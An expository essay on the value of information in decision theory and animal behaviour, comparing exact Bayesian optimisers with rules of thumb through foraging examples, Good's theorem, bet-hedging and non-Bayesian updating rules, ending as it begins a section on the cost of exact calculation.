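# Rules of thumb, Bayesian optimisation and the value of information

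## Bayesian optimisers, rules of thumb and the value of information

The value of information is how much an agent can raise its expected payoff by making an observation before it acts. Statisticians use it to decide whether another trial is worth running, and biologists use it to work out when an animal should look before it feeds or picks a mate. The standard definition assumes that the agent is an exact Bayesian optimiser. Such an agent assigns correct probabilities to the possible states of the world, updates them by Bayes' rule after each observation, and always takes the action with the highest expected payoff.

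Few biologists think that real organisms are Bayesian optimisers. Field and Bonsall (2017), in *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial*, report a common suspicion that organisms follow rules of thumb, simpler procedures that only approximate the optimal strategy. The standard measure of the value of information applies only to someone who uses a Bayes decision rule, which *Evaluating the relative contribution of data sources in a Bayesian analysis* (2020) lists as a limitation. An agent with a simpler rule may gain less from an observation than the formula gives, and may even lose. How useful the measure is for animals, people and AI systems therefore depends on how closely their behaviour matches a Bayesian optimiser's.

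### A patch that is rich or poor

Suppose an animal finds a patch of ground that is either rich or poor in food, and that half of all such patches are rich. The payoff is 20 units for entering a rich patch and 0 for staying out. It is −30 for entering a poor patch, because the animal spends energy and exposes itself to predators for very little food. The animal's prior is the probability it assigns to the patch being rich before it has observed anything, here 1/2. The expected payoff of an action is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. For entering, that is 1/2 × 20 − 1/2 × 30 = −5, so an optimiser relying only on its prior stays out.

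More generally, if the animal believes with probability p that the patch is rich, the expected gain from entering is 20p − 30(1 − p), or 50p − 30. This is positive only when p is above 3/5.

Now let the animal smell the patch first. The scent is strong at 80% of rich patches and at 20% of poor ones, which makes it a cue that is correct 80% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probability that the animal should hold after the observation:

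P(rich | strong scent) = P(strong scent | rich) × P(rich) / P(strong scent)

The denominator is the total probability of a strong scent, which is 0.8 × 0.5 from rich patches plus 0.2 × 0.5 from poor ones, or 0.5. The posterior is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, well above 3/5, so the animal should go in. After a weak scent the same calculation gives 0.2, so it should stay out.

The value of information is the expected payoff of the best choices made after an observation, minus that of the best choice made without it. Field and Bonsall, who measure payoff in reproductive value, write it as

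I = E[V(ũ, Q)] − V(u\*, P)

Here P is the prior and u\* is the best action under P. Q is the posterior, which depends on the observation, and ũ is the best action under Q. V is the expected payoff of an action under given probabilities, and E is the average over the possible observations.

An animal that could always tell rich patches from poor ones would enter only the rich half, for an average gain of 1/2 × 20 = 10. Without information it gets 0, so perfect information is worth 10. *Value of Information* (2017) explains that the value of perfect information is an upper bound on the expected gain from any new data, so no other observation about the patch can be worth more than 10. The scent is strong half the time, and entering then yields 50 × 0.8 − 30 = 10 on average. The other half of the time it is weak and the animal gets 0, so the scent is worth 5 on average.

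The value of 5 is a long-run average. One in five patches with a strong scent is poor, and an animal that enters one loses 30. The value also depends on the scent being accurate enough to change what the animal does. A scent that was correct only 55% of the time could raise the belief to at most 0.55, so the optimiser would stay out whatever it smelled, and the scent would have no value. The calculation also assumes that the scent is free. If sniffing used up 2 units, the net gain would be 3, and if it used up 6, the animal would do better not to sniff. There is a theorem that a free observation never has a negative expected value for an exact optimiser, but it does not cover an agent that uses the observation badly.

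### Rules of thumb and their sources

A rule of thumb, or heuristic, is a simple procedure for acting that ignores some information or skips the full calculation. Biologists tend to say "rule of thumb" and psychologists "heuristic", and Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005), in *Simple heuristics and rules of thumb*, treat the two as roughly equivalent. One of their examples is a player catching a high ball, who can adjust running speed to keep the angle of gaze constant, without estimating where the ball will land. Another is "take the best", in which someone judging which of two cities is larger checks cues in order of reliability, such as having a university or a top football team, and decides on the first one that differs between the cities. Herbert Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, described a house seller who sets an acceptable price and takes an offer that exceeds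 it.

The obvious rule for the patch is "enter if the scent is strong". An animal can follow this rule without using probabilities. As long as half the patches are rich and the scent is 80% reliable, it makes the same choices as the optimiser and earns the same 5.

An animal's rules come from its ancestors' experience, its own, or both. McNamara, Green and Olsson (2006), in *Bayes' theorem and its applications in animal behaviour*, express this in terms of priors. Where the kinds of habitat and their frequencies have been stable for generations, natural selection can produce animals that behave as if they knew those frequencies. Such inherited rules can be rigid. A squirrel whose ancestors met only owls may never learn to deal with snakes. An animal whose ancestors always lived among predators may never learn that a laboratory is safe, because its prior probability of safety is in effect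 zero and no evidence can raise a prior of zero. An animal can also learn a rule from its own past, as when it estimates the chance of rain today from the share of earlier days on which rain fell.

In practice the two mix. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer point out that the order of cues in take-the-best could come from natural selection, instruction or trial and error. In an AI model, training corresponds to ancestry because it shapes the rule before the model encounters the case at hand, while what the model reads during a task corresponds to an animal's own experience.

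Where a rule comes from affects what we can learn from an experiment. McNamara and colleagues expect evolved rules to do very well in the environment where a species evolved, but possibly badly in an unusual one such as a laboratory. Many different rules may do about equally well in the original environment but produce different behaviour under a novel treatment, so it is hard to predict from theory alone how an animal will respond.

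### Behaving, representing and computing

People who call an agent "Bayesian" may mean that it behaves as a Bayesian optimiser would, or that it represents probabilities in a brain or in the internal activity of a neural network. Or they may mean that it computes with those probabilities, combining them by Bayes' rule and choosing by expected payoff. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) warns that it is tempting to see behaviour consistent with Bayesian inference and assume that something like Bayes' rule is at work inside people's heads.

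McNamara and colleagues have a neat case of the behaviour without the rest. A squirrel cracks nuts of two kinds that look alike. Three quarters are easy and take one minute on average, and one quarter are hard and take five, with the time to crack each kind following an exponential distribution. The longer a nut resists, the more likely it is to be hard, and the expected further time after t minutes of failure is

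1 + 4 / (3e^(−0.8t) + 1)

This comes to 2 minutes at the start, about 3.5 after two minutes of failure and about 4.8 after five. The fraction is four times the posterior probability that the nut is hard, so a statistician would derive the curve using Bayes' rule. The squirrel can instead learn from experience how much longer an unopened nut tends to take, and give up at the right moment without knowing that there are two kinds of nut.

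Researchers test for Bayesian behaviour by comparing animals' choices with the predictions of a Bayesian model and its rivals. According to McNamara and colleagues, a strong test holds either the prior or the current evidence fixed, changes the other, and checks that behaviour shifts in the appropriate direction. Experimenters can do this with a prior that the animal learned. They cannot change an inherited prior, so they have to compare populations or species with different histories. Behaviour can also shift in the appropriate direction without Bayesian updating. In a hypothetical case that McNamara and colleagues discuss, a female inspects males one after another and lowers her standard as time passes, regardless of the quality of the males she has seen. In a year of poor males she rejects the early ones and ends up less choosy, as though she had learned that the year was poor.

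Critics of Bayesian theories have long complained that almost any behaviour fits some probabilistic model if the modeller can choose the prior freely. In *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer*, Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024) accept this complaint but reject the usual remedy of insisting on the optimal prior, because a statistician with a wrong model is still reasoning with probabilities. A good fit is therefore weak evidence unless the prior is chosen independently of the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

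To show that an agent represents probabilities, a researcher has to find something internal that varies with them and that the agent uses. The second condition is essential because an outside observer could calculate probabilities from the light on the retina, yet nobody would say that the retina represents them. Haefner, Savin and colleagues (2024), in *How does the brain compute with probabilities?*, require both a mapping from neural activity to probability distributions and later processing that respects the mapping and the rules of probability. On that definition, representing probabilities already involves some computing, so there is no sharp line between claiming that an agent represents probabilities and claiming that it computes with them. Lippl and colleagues propose a more practical check. The internal signal should be the same whatever the source of the uncertainty, so it should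 not matter whether darkness or fog makes an approaching car hard to judge.

People and other animals fairly clearly register uncertainty in some form. They choose a smaller but certain reward over a gamble on their own judgement more often when the judgement is hard. It is less clear that they use uncertainty as Bayes' rule prescribes. Adler and Ma (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports*, found that people did take sensory uncertainty into account when reporting their confidence, but that simple heuristic models described the reports better than the Bayesian one. Koblinger, Fiser and Lengyel (2021), in *Representations of uncertainty*, judge that there is not yet enough behavioural evidence that the brain represents probabilities at every stage of perception, and Haefner and colleagues see no consensus on how neurons would encode them.

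Changing an animal's circumstances can show whether it computes or follows a rule of thumb. Suppose the animal is moved to a region where only one patch in ten is rich, and has a chance to learn this before it smells anything there. Now 8% of all patches are rich with a strong scent and 18% are poor with a strong scent, so the posterior probability that a strongly scented patch is rich is 8/26, or about 0.31. An agent that combines prior and cue by Bayes' rule stays out of such patches immediately, while an agent with the rule "enter if the scent is strong" goes in. The test depends on the first choices after the move, because trial and error could eventually teach the second agent to stay out too.

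Lin, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Are we really Bayesian?*, ran a test of this kind on people. Participants saw five dots, the splashes from a coin thrown into a pond, and placed a net where they thought the coin was. The accuracy of the thrower set the prior and the scatter of the dots set the quality of the evidence. During training, people weighted the two in the Bayesian direction. The researchers then paired a familiar thrower with a degree of scatter that participants had seen before, but never with that thrower. They scored the response on a scale where 0 is no adjustment and 1 is the full adjustment that a Bayesian with the same person's own estimates would make. In the first set of participants, those who had learned the throwers one after the other averaged 0.59 and those who had learned them together averaged 0.46, a difference that was not statistically significant. People who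 had looked Bayesian in training therefore made only about half the adjustment that Bayes' rule requires, though this was still more than memorised responses alone would produce.

Researchers can also read and alter a language model's internal activity. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of one model that recommend flights to a user whose preferences they must infer from earlier choices. One version was trained on the recommendations of an exact Bayesian assistant and agreed with the assistant's best choice in 84% of cases. The other was trained on the users' true choices and agreed in 69%. Linear readouts recovered beliefs about the user from the internal activity of both. The researchers then overwrote part of that activity to encode a different belief, and checked whether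 the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same when it should. The version with Bayesian training scored 0.77 on this test. The other scored 0.52, close to chance, so its recommendations hardly used the beliefs about the user that it encoded.

The value of information depends on what an agent does after each observation, so two agents that make the same choices gain the same amount, however they arrive at those choices. But an agent's inner workings matter for predicting how it will respond to an untested cue or behave in an untested environment.

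### Where the ideas came from

The measure comes from statistical decision theory. Both *Evaluating the relative contribution of data sources in a Bayesian analysis* and *Value of Information* trace it to a book that Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer published in 1961, and Ronald Howard's paper *Information Value Theory* followed in 1966. Its purpose was to work out which data are worth collecting. In medicine, an analyst can choose the size of a trial to maximise the value of its results minus the cost of getting them. An analyst who already plans to do the Bayesian calculation comes close to the agent in the definition. The difficulty arises when somebody applies the measure to an agent that does no such calculation.

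McNamara and colleagues date Bayesian models of foraging to a 1977 paper by Oaten, who showed that a forager may do much better if it uses what it learns while searching a patch. In 1980 McNamara and Alasdair Houston applied statistical decision theory to animal behaviour more broadly. They added that an animal may act as if it knew the frequencies of different habitats without classifying its surroundings in that way.

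Research on heuristics started from doubts that people optimise. Simon wrote that there was "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform the full calculation in choices of any complexity, though he allowed that the unconscious might be better at it than the conscious mind. He wanted a theory of choice that fitted the information and computing capacity organisms actually have. From the 1990s, Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues wrote heuristics out step by step, precisely enough to test them by computer against standard statistical methods.

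Several kinds of evidence bear on how well rules stand in for the optimiser. Proofs establish what is true of every exact optimiser, and how hard exact calculation becomes as problems grow. In simulations, researchers know the true probabilities, so they can measure how much worse a rule performs than a Bayesian learner. Animal experiments test the rules that animals actually use, but researchers have to infer the animals' beliefs. People can state their beliefs as numbers, which helps researchers distinguish a wrong belief from a poor choice. Researchers can give AI models the same problem as often as they like. They can also check whether the models' stated probabilities are coherent and how the models update them, as *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) does.

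All of this bears on a second quantity, the realised value of information, which is the same difference in expected payoff computed for the rule the agent actually follows and with the true probabilities. For example, an animal might enter a patch when the scent is strong and stay out when it smells nothing. If half the patches are rich, the scent is worth 5 to both this animal and the optimiser. If one in ten is rich, the optimiser ignores the scent and loses nothing, but the animal loses 3.8 units per patch by following its rule.

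## What can be proved about the value of information

A free observation never lowers an exact optimiser's expected payoff. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967 to answer a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. In the puzzle, a gambler can work out the probability that a horse called Eclipse will win from one fact, that the champion jockey will ride it, or from that fact and many others. On the theory of probability that Ayer was criticising, both figures are correct relative to their own evidence, so it is hard to say why anyone should prefer to bet using the one based on more evidence. Good answered that using more evidence gives an expected payoff at least as high as using less.

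The idea is older than Good's paper. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds a closely related argument in a 1931 article by Hosiasson, a Polish logician. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a two-page note that lay in an archive until 1986, and L. J. Savage included a proof in his 1954 book on the foundations of statistics. McNamara and Dall brought the theorem into biology in 2010, with reproductive value as the payoff.

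### Why a free observation cannot hurt an optimiser

Field and Bonsall set out the proof in the notation of the patch example. The first step is to show that the posteriors average to the prior. Let pᵢ be the prior probability of state i, and let f(x | i) be the probability of observing x in that state. By Bayes' rule, the posterior of state i after observing x, multiplied by the total probability of observing x, equals pᵢ f(x | i). Adding this up over all observations gives pᵢ times the sum of f(x | i). That sum is 1, because the animal must observe something in any state, so the average posterior is pᵢ. In the patch example, the two posteriors, 0.8 and 0.2, are equally likely and average to the prior of 0.5, so the animal can expect sniffing to make it more certain but not more optimistic.

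The expected payoff of a fixed action is a weighted sum of the probabilities, so it has the same average before and after the observation:

E[V(u\*, Q)] = V(u\*, P)

An animal that entered every patch whatever it smelled would expect 10 after a strong scent and −20 after a weak one. The average is −5, the same as it would expect without sniffing.

The second step compares actions at each posterior. By definition, the best action at a posterior is at least as good there as the action that was best under the prior:

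V(ũ, Q) ≥ V(u\*, Q)

If this is true for every observation, it is true on average. Combining the two steps gives

E[V(ũ, Q)] ≥ E[V(u\*, Q)] = V(u\*, P)

The value of information is the left side minus the right side, so it is never negative. An optimiser can always ignore what it observes, and it changes its plan only when the change is an improvement.

The proof assumes that looking is free and doesn't change the state of the world or the payoffs, so it doesn't cover an animal whose sniffing alerts a predator. It also assumes that the agent updates using the same probabilities we use to average its payoffs. An agent with a wrong prior will still expect to gain from looking, but it may lose on average under the true probabilities. If it believes that half of all patches are rich when only one in ten is, it will enter strongly scented patches and lose 3.8 units per patch on average, just like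 the animal with the fixed rule.

Wolfgang Schwarz questions another assumption, that the agent will take the best action once it has looked. His example is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a closed box contains money only if a predictor expected the agent to take that box alone. The formula may give the wrong value for looking if the agent expects to choose an action other than the one the formula ranks highest.

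### When an observation is worth nothing

The second step also shows that the value is exactly zero when a single action is best after every observation that could occur. If any possible observation would make the old action strictly worse than another, the value is positive.

Field and Bonsall derive narrower conditions under which the value of information is zero. One is that only one observation can occur, as when an animal is temporarily safe from predators and would see no predator however often it looked. Another is that all the actions the animal might take after other observations have a reproductive value of zero, as when only one response to an attack offers any chance of survival. In mixed cases, an animal may be able to respond to a cue that will not occur at present, or may observe a cue but be unable to respond adequately.

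These conditions are sufficient for an observation to be worthless, but not necessary. Suppose the animal from the patch example has 40 units in reserve, so it ends up with 60 after entering a rich patch, 10 after entering a poor one and 40 after staying out. A scent that is correct 55% of the time is still worth nothing, because staying out is best whatever the animal smells. Yet none of Field and Bonsall's conditions holds, because both scents occur and staying out leaves the animal with 40 units rather than zero.

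### Small amounts of information

The scent that is correct 55% of the time illustrates a more general result. Suppose we vary the scent's accuracy but keep the original payoffs, with half of all patches rich. The posterior probability that a patch is rich after a strong scent then equals the scent's accuracy, and the animal enters only if this is above 60%.

| Accuracy of the scent | Value of sniffing |
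|---|---|
| 50% (pure chance) | 0 |
| 55% | 0 |
| 60% | 0 |
| 70% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 90% | 7.5 |
| 100% | 10 |

The first ten percentage points above chance are worth nothing, and each further point is worth 0.25.

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved in 1984 that, under certain conditions, the marginal value of information is zero when the agent has none. *Rational inattention and timing of information provision* (Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues, 2020) states the result for a source whose quality can rise smoothly from zero, where zero means that the observation is unrelated to the state. The result holds if the probabilities of the observations change smoothly with quality and the agent's best action does not jump. The gain from a very small amount of information is then negligible even compared with the amount. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2000)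 points out that if the marginal value starts at zero and information ends up worth something, the marginal value must rise over some range.

An agent that starts out indifferent is an exception. If 60% of patches are rich, entering and staying out both have an expected payoff of 0, and even a slightly informative scent breaks the tie. Each percentage point of accuracy is worth 0.24, starting with the first. Aycinena and colleagues regard exact indifference as a rare special case.

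The result also depends on how we measure the amount of information. Suppose a scent is always perfectly accurate but reaches the animal at only some patches. If we measure the amount by the share of patches where the animal can smell it, the value is 10 times that share, so even a small amount of information is worth something. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, reports that one natural way of measuring the amount gives diminishing returns throughout, whereas another almost never does. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* gives a condition on the information source alone that guarantees a marginal value of zero at the start, whatever the agent's preferences.

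A laboratory experiment shows how this can affect a decision to buy information. In *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues (2023) asked 156 students to guess whether a jar held 60% red balls and 40% blue, or the reverse. The two were equally likely. Each student saw four balls for free and could buy up to five more. Someone who has seen three red balls and one blue should guess red. One or two more balls can at most produce a tie, so they are worth nothing. Three more could change the guess, but only if all three are blue, which happens about 11% of the time.

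Now suppose that the student has seen only two balls, both red, and will see two more for free after deciding how many to buy. The probability that the jar is red is still 9/13. But a single purchased ball, combined with the free ones, could now change which colour the student favours. As the theory predicts, students who favoured one colour bought more balls when they knew that free ones were still to come. Those with no reason to favour either colour bought fewer.

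### What a cost changes

If no observation could change what the animal does, looking leaves it worse off by exactly what it gives up to look. Field and Bonsall mean this when they write that the value of information can be negative. The theorem still holds, because it concerns free information.

If small amounts of information are worth nothing and gathering information uses up resources, it can be best to gather either a lot or none. In the example where half the patches are rich, suppose that the animal loses 0.1 units for each percentage point by which its sense of smell improves on chance. At 60% accuracy it has lost 1 unit and gained nothing. Its gains match its losses at about 67%, and it does best with perfect accuracy, where it gains 10 units and loses 5. An animal that improved its sense of smell in small steps, and stopped as soon as a step brought no net gain, would stop at the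 first step.

Field and Bonsall apply their result to sleep, which differs from rest in that the animal becomes less responsive to its surroundings. This is harder to explain than keeping still, which makes sense when moving about is dangerous or pointless. They suggest that reduced responsiveness could be worthwhile by itself, whereas the usual explanation is that sleep serves some vital function that requires it.

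In Field and Bonsall's model, an animal chooses between being active and being inactive. It loses a by being active when it should rest, and b by resting when it should be active. It should rest if the probability that resting is right exceeds b / (a + b). Keeping watch is useful only if an observation could push the probability below that threshold. During a long stretch of constant conditions no observation would, so an animal that monitors its surroundings wastes the effort. Field and Bonsall propose that sleep's vital functions may have evolved after the shutdown.

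This shows that a shutdown could evolve without a vital function, but not that it did. In the model, a resting animal will observe nothing that matters. That assumption is doubtful for any animal with predators. Suppose the chance of an attack in an hour is one in a thousand, and fleeing would be worth 500 units to an alert animal. Keeping watch is then worth 0.5 units an hour, and shutting down is better only if it saves more than that. Field and Bonsall do not estimate the benefit of keeping watch or the saving from shutting down for any species.

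### Average gains and typical gains

Field and Bonsall also argue that collecting information may not benefit an animal that follows a rule of thumb, even if looking is free. An animal that learns a rule from its own experience will be guided by what typically happens to it, but the value of information is an average. If the gains from looking are usually small or negative but occasionally very large, the average may be positive while the typical gain is negative. They conclude that the animal will not benefit in that case.

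They measure the gain from a particular observation as

G = V(ũ, Q) − V(u\*, P)

This is the expected payoff of the new action under the posterior, minus the expected payoff of the old action under the prior. It averages to the value of information, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular observation helped, as an example with two actions shows.

Suppose action A yields 20 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing, while action B always yields 3. A has an expected payoff of 4, so an optimiser with no other information chooses A. If it could find out beforehand what A would yield, it would choose A when A yields 20 and B otherwise. Its expected payoff would then be 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 3 = 6.4, so perfect information is worth 2.4.

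| | A would pay 20 | A would pay nothing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
| Best action after looking | A | B | |
| Payoff after looking | 20 | 3 | 6.4 |
| Payoff of A, the old choice | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| G | 16 | −1 | 2.4 |
| Conditional value of information | 0 | 3 | 2.4 |

In 80% of cases G is −1, because the agent expected 4 and now gets 3. Yet looking helped in these cases, because the agent switched to B and gained 3 units instead of choosing A and receiving nothing. In the other 20% of cases G is 16, although looking made no difference, since the agent would have chosen A anyway.

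The last row of the table gives the conditional value of information, which is how much better the new action is than the old one when we judge both by the posterior. G is the sum of this and a second term:

G = [V(ũ, Q) − V(u\*, Q)] + [V(u\*, Q) − V(u\*, P)]

The first bracket is the conditional value of information, which is never negative for an optimiser. The second is the change in the prospects of the old action, which is good or bad news. In the common case, the news is −4 and the information is worth 3, so the total is −1. The first step of the proof shows that the news averages to zero. A negative G can therefore only mean that the agent has learned something disappointing, which would have been true whether or not it looked. So Field and Bonsall's argument doesn't show that free information harms an agent that responds to it well, however skewed the gains are.

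An animal might still learn the wrong lesson from experience. If it compared its payoff after each look with the 4 units it was used to, it would be disappointed four times out of five and might stop looking, which would leave it worse off.

The problem is more plausible when looking has a cost. Suppose that 90% of patches are rich, with payoffs of 20 and −30 as before, and that the animal can pay 1 unit to learn for certain which kind a patch is. Without looking, it should enter every patch, for an average payoff of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 30 = 15. If it looks, it enters only the rich ones, for an average of 18 before the cost. Looking therefore raises the average payoff by 3, or by 2 after the cost.

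But nine looks in ten reveal a rich patch, which the animal would have entered anyway, so it loses 1 unit by looking. The other look in ten saves it from a loss of 30, leaving it 29 ahead. The chance that five looks in a row bring no benefit is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and for ten looks it is still 35%. An animal that judges looking by its own early results may well learn to stop, as people tend to do when the benefits of exploring are rare. It will then do worse by an average of 2 units per patch than if it had kept looking. It might start looking again after entering a poor patch, but only if its rule links that loss to not having looked.

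The part of Field and Bonsall's argument that holds up is that typical experience can mislead an animal about whether to look, even when looking is worthwhile. This affects learned rules more than inherited ones, because natural selection acts on the results of many animals over many generations, which include the rare large benefits.

### Which average natural selection favours

Another reason to question the ordinary average is that natural selection doesn't always favour the strategy with the highest expected number of offspring in a single generation, as *The fitness value of information* (Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2010) points out. When every member of a generation faces the same conditions, such as a drought, selection favours the strategy with the highest long-term growth rate, which is the one that maximises the average logarithm of fitness.

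In one of their examples, an organism can develop in either of two forms. The first has a fitness of 5 in one kind of year, which we can call wet, and 1 in the other, which we can call dry. The second has a fitness of 1 in wet years and 3 in dry years. If wet and dry years are equally common and every individual takes the first form, average fitness is 3, the highest possible without a cue. But growth compounds from year to year, so over one wet and one dry year the population grows by a factor of 5 × 1 = 5, or about 2.24 a year.

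A lineage can grow faster by spreading its risks. If 62.5% of its members take the first form, its average fitness is 3.5 in wet years and 1.75 in dry ones. Its fitness averaged over both is only about 2.6, but the lineage grows by a factor of about 2.47 a year and eventually outnumbers the other lineage. Biologists call this bet-hedging, and desert plants whose seeds germinate over several years are a standard example.

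If a cue reveals the coming year to everyone, all members can take the right form, and growth rises to the square root of 5 × 3, or about 3.87 a year. The cue is worth 1 unit of expected fitness, which rises from 3 to 4, and it multiplies the yearly growth rate by about 1.56. The non-negativity theorem still applies, with the logarithm of fitness as the payoff, because a lineage can always ignore the cue.

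Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues prove that the value of a shared cue for growth cannot exceed the mutual information between the cue and the environment, which measures how much the cue reduces uncertainty about the environment. Each bit of mutual information can at most double the yearly growth factor. The cue in the example supplies one bit, so its factor of 1.56 is below the limit of 2. The value can reach the limit exactly when the wrong form is always fatal. If there are ten equally likely environments and organisms survive only in the one that matches their form, a tenth survive without a cue. A cue that narrows the possibilities to five supplies one bit and doubles the surviving share to a fifth.

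The limit does not hold when each individual senses its own signal. *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells* (Kobayashi and Sughiyama, 2019) shows that such signals are on average worth more than their mutual information, because selection favours the individuals that happen to get better signals.

In the example with A and B, it therefore matters whether A succeeds or fails for all animals together. If the payoffs are offspring and A succeeds or fails independently for each animal, a lineage that always chooses A averages 4 and does better than one that always chooses B. If A fails for every animal in the same year, the lineage that always chooses A dies out in the first bad year. Field and Bonsall are right that the ordinary mean can be the wrong measure, but selection then favours the mean of the logarithm, and free information cannot have a negative value by that measure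 either.

### Agents that overreact or underreact

An agent that doesn't update by Bayes' rule has no such guarantee. It may overreact, moving its beliefs further from the prior than Bayes' rule prescribes, or underreact, moving them less far. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, works through a case of each, using the payoffs from the patch example and a prior of 1/2.

The overreactor can lose from a scent that is missing from two ninths of the poor patches and present in all other patches. If the scent is missing, the patch is certainly poor. If it is present, the posterior is 9/16, or about 0.56. That is below the threshold of 0.6, so an optimiser stays out either way and gets 0. The overreactor reads 9/16 as 5/8, or 0.625, and goes in. The true expected payoff of entering is 50 × 9/16 − 30 = −1.875. The scent is present in eight patches out of nine, so this free information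 lowers the animal's average payoff by about 1.67 units per patch. The loss grows with the stakes, and for any agent that overreacts there are decision problems in which the loss from information is as large as one likes.

Information never leaves an agent that underreacts worse off than no information, as Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed in 1997 and Luca Braghieri in 2023. Suppose underreaction leaves the agent's belief somewhere between the prior and the correct posterior, and the agent still switches to a new action. The new action has a higher expected payoff than the old one at the agent's belief, but did not at the prior. The difference between the two expected payoffs changes linearly with the agent's belief, so the new action's advantage must be at least as large at the correct posterior, which lies further in the same direction. The agent may miss some worthwhile switches,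 but it never makes one that lowers its expected payoff.

Underreaction can still cause harm when a source improves. To compare sources, economists use an ordering that David Blackwell introduced in the early 1950s. One source is more informative than another in Blackwell's sense if it gives every Bayesian optimiser at least as high an expected payoff in every decision problem. Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when adding noise to the first source can reproduce the second. For example, misreporting a scent at random one time in six reduces its accuracy from 80% to 70%. Many pairs of sources have no ranking, such as a cue that identifies some rich patches with certainty and another that identifies some poor ones.

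Whitmeyer's underreactor moves only halfway from the prior to the correct posterior. With the first source, the correct posterior is 0 a third of the time and 3/4 otherwise. When it is 3/4, the agent's belief rises only to 5/8, which is still above the threshold, so it enters and earns 50 × 3/4 − 30 = 7.5. On average it gets 2/3 × 7.5 = 5, the same as an optimiser would.

The second source is more informative because it divides the cases with a posterior of 3/4 into two equal groups, with posteriors of 5/8 and 7/8. An optimiser enters in both groups and still averages 5. The underreactor reads 7/8 as 11/16 and enters, but it reads 5/8 as 9/16 and stays out, missing an expected gain of 1.25. Its average falls to 1/3 × 13.75, or about 4.58, which is still better than with no information but worse than with the less informative source.

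### Which updating rules always benefit from better information

Whitmeyer asks whether any non-Bayesian agent can avoid both kinds of harm. The main result covers agents that distort beliefs systematically, meaning that the agent's posterior depends only on the correct posterior, not on the source it came from. Examples are an agent whose posterior is 5/8 whenever the correct one is 3/4, and an agent that overreacts to everything by a fixed formula.

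An updating rule is Blackwell monotone if a more informative source never lowers the agent's expected payoff in any decision problem. It is strictly Blackwell monotone if a strictly more informative source also gives the agent a higher expected payoff in at least one decision problem. Whitmeyer proves that Bayes' rule is the only systematic distortion that is strictly Blackwell monotone. Several well-known psychological models are not even Blackwell monotone, including Ward Edwards's model of "conservative" Bayesians, who revise their beliefs too little, and Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag's model of confirmation bias.

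The proof for agents that keep their beliefs unchanged when they learn nothing has three parts. If the agent makes any mistake other than underreaction, there is a decision problem in which some information is worse than none, as with the overreactor. If it underreacts, it must keep beliefs in the right order, so that stronger evidence never leaves it with a weaker belief. To avoid the second kind of harm, it must also hold the same belief across a range of correct posteriors. But then it cannot benefit from a source that distinguishes between posteriors within that range, so the rule is not strictly monotone.

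If the word "strictly" is dropped, a few other rules also qualify. One is never to change one's mind, since information then can neither help nor harm. When there are only two possible states, an agent can also avoid extreme beliefs. For example, it might update correctly between 0.1 and 0.9 but treat every posterior above 0.9 as 0.9 and every one below 0.1 as 0.1. Better information never harms this agent, though some of it is wasted.

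There are other exceptions if the agent's distortion can depend on the source. Whitmeyer constructs a strictly monotone rule for two states in which the limits on belief widen as the source becomes more informative. With a prior of 1/2 and a scent that is correct 80% of the time, the limits are 0.32 and 0.68, so the agent believes 0.68 where Bayes' rule gives 0.8. With a perfect scent there are no limits. This agent always benefits from better information, but it has to treat the same evidence differently depending on what else it might have observed. If we require an agent to learn nothing from an uninformative source, and to read an observation in the same way whenever its probability in each state is unchanged, Bayes' rule is again the only strictly monotone rule.

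These results set strict conditions because they cover every decision problem, whereas an animal may face only one. For a fixed problem with a limited set of actions, Whitmeyer finds that a systematic distortion is safe only if the agent behaves, with at most negligible exceptions, like a Bayesian optimiser that ignores some of the actions. With only two actions, as in the patch example, the animal must enter when the correct posterior is above 0.6 and stay out when it is below, or else always do the same thing. An animal that waited for a posterior of 0.7 would lose from some improvements in its information, though not necessarily from most of them. If it meets only a few kinds of cue, it may never meet a harmful one.

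The results also depend on whose beliefs we use to judge the outcome. So far we have used the correct posterior. If we use the agent's own beliefs instead, some information is always at least as good as none, because whenever the agent changes its action, it believes the change is an improvement. The overreactor believes it gains 1.25 each time it enters, or about 1.11 per patch, but it actually loses 1.67.

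By this standard, more rules benefit from better information. The strictly monotone rules are those that keep different posteriors distinct and scale the correct posterior by a constant and shift it, or do the equivalent when there are more than two states. Moving halfway from the prior to the correct posterior is such a rule. By its own beliefs, Whitmeyer's underreactor gains about 0.83 from the first source and 1.46 from the second, so it would prefer the second, although its true payoff falls from 5 to 4.58. The realised value of information uses the true probabilities because an animal's survival depends on how much food there really is.

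## The cost of exact calculation

In the patch example, the animal has one yes-or-no question and one scent as evidence, so calculating the posterior takes one line of arithmetic. Real surroundings contain many more unknowns, and each yes-or-no unknown doubles the number of possible states. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 joint states, and thirty have about a billion. Three hundred have about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no brain or computer could store a separate probability for each state.

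### How hard the problems are

A Bayesian network can remedy the storage problem. It is a diagram that links each variable to the few others it directly depends on, with a small table of probabilities for each variable. If each of 300 variables depends directly on at most two others, four numbers per variable are enough, or 1,200 in all. But calculating a posterior from the network can still take a very long time, and so can finding the most probable explanation of the evidence, as Shimony (1994) proved in *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard*.

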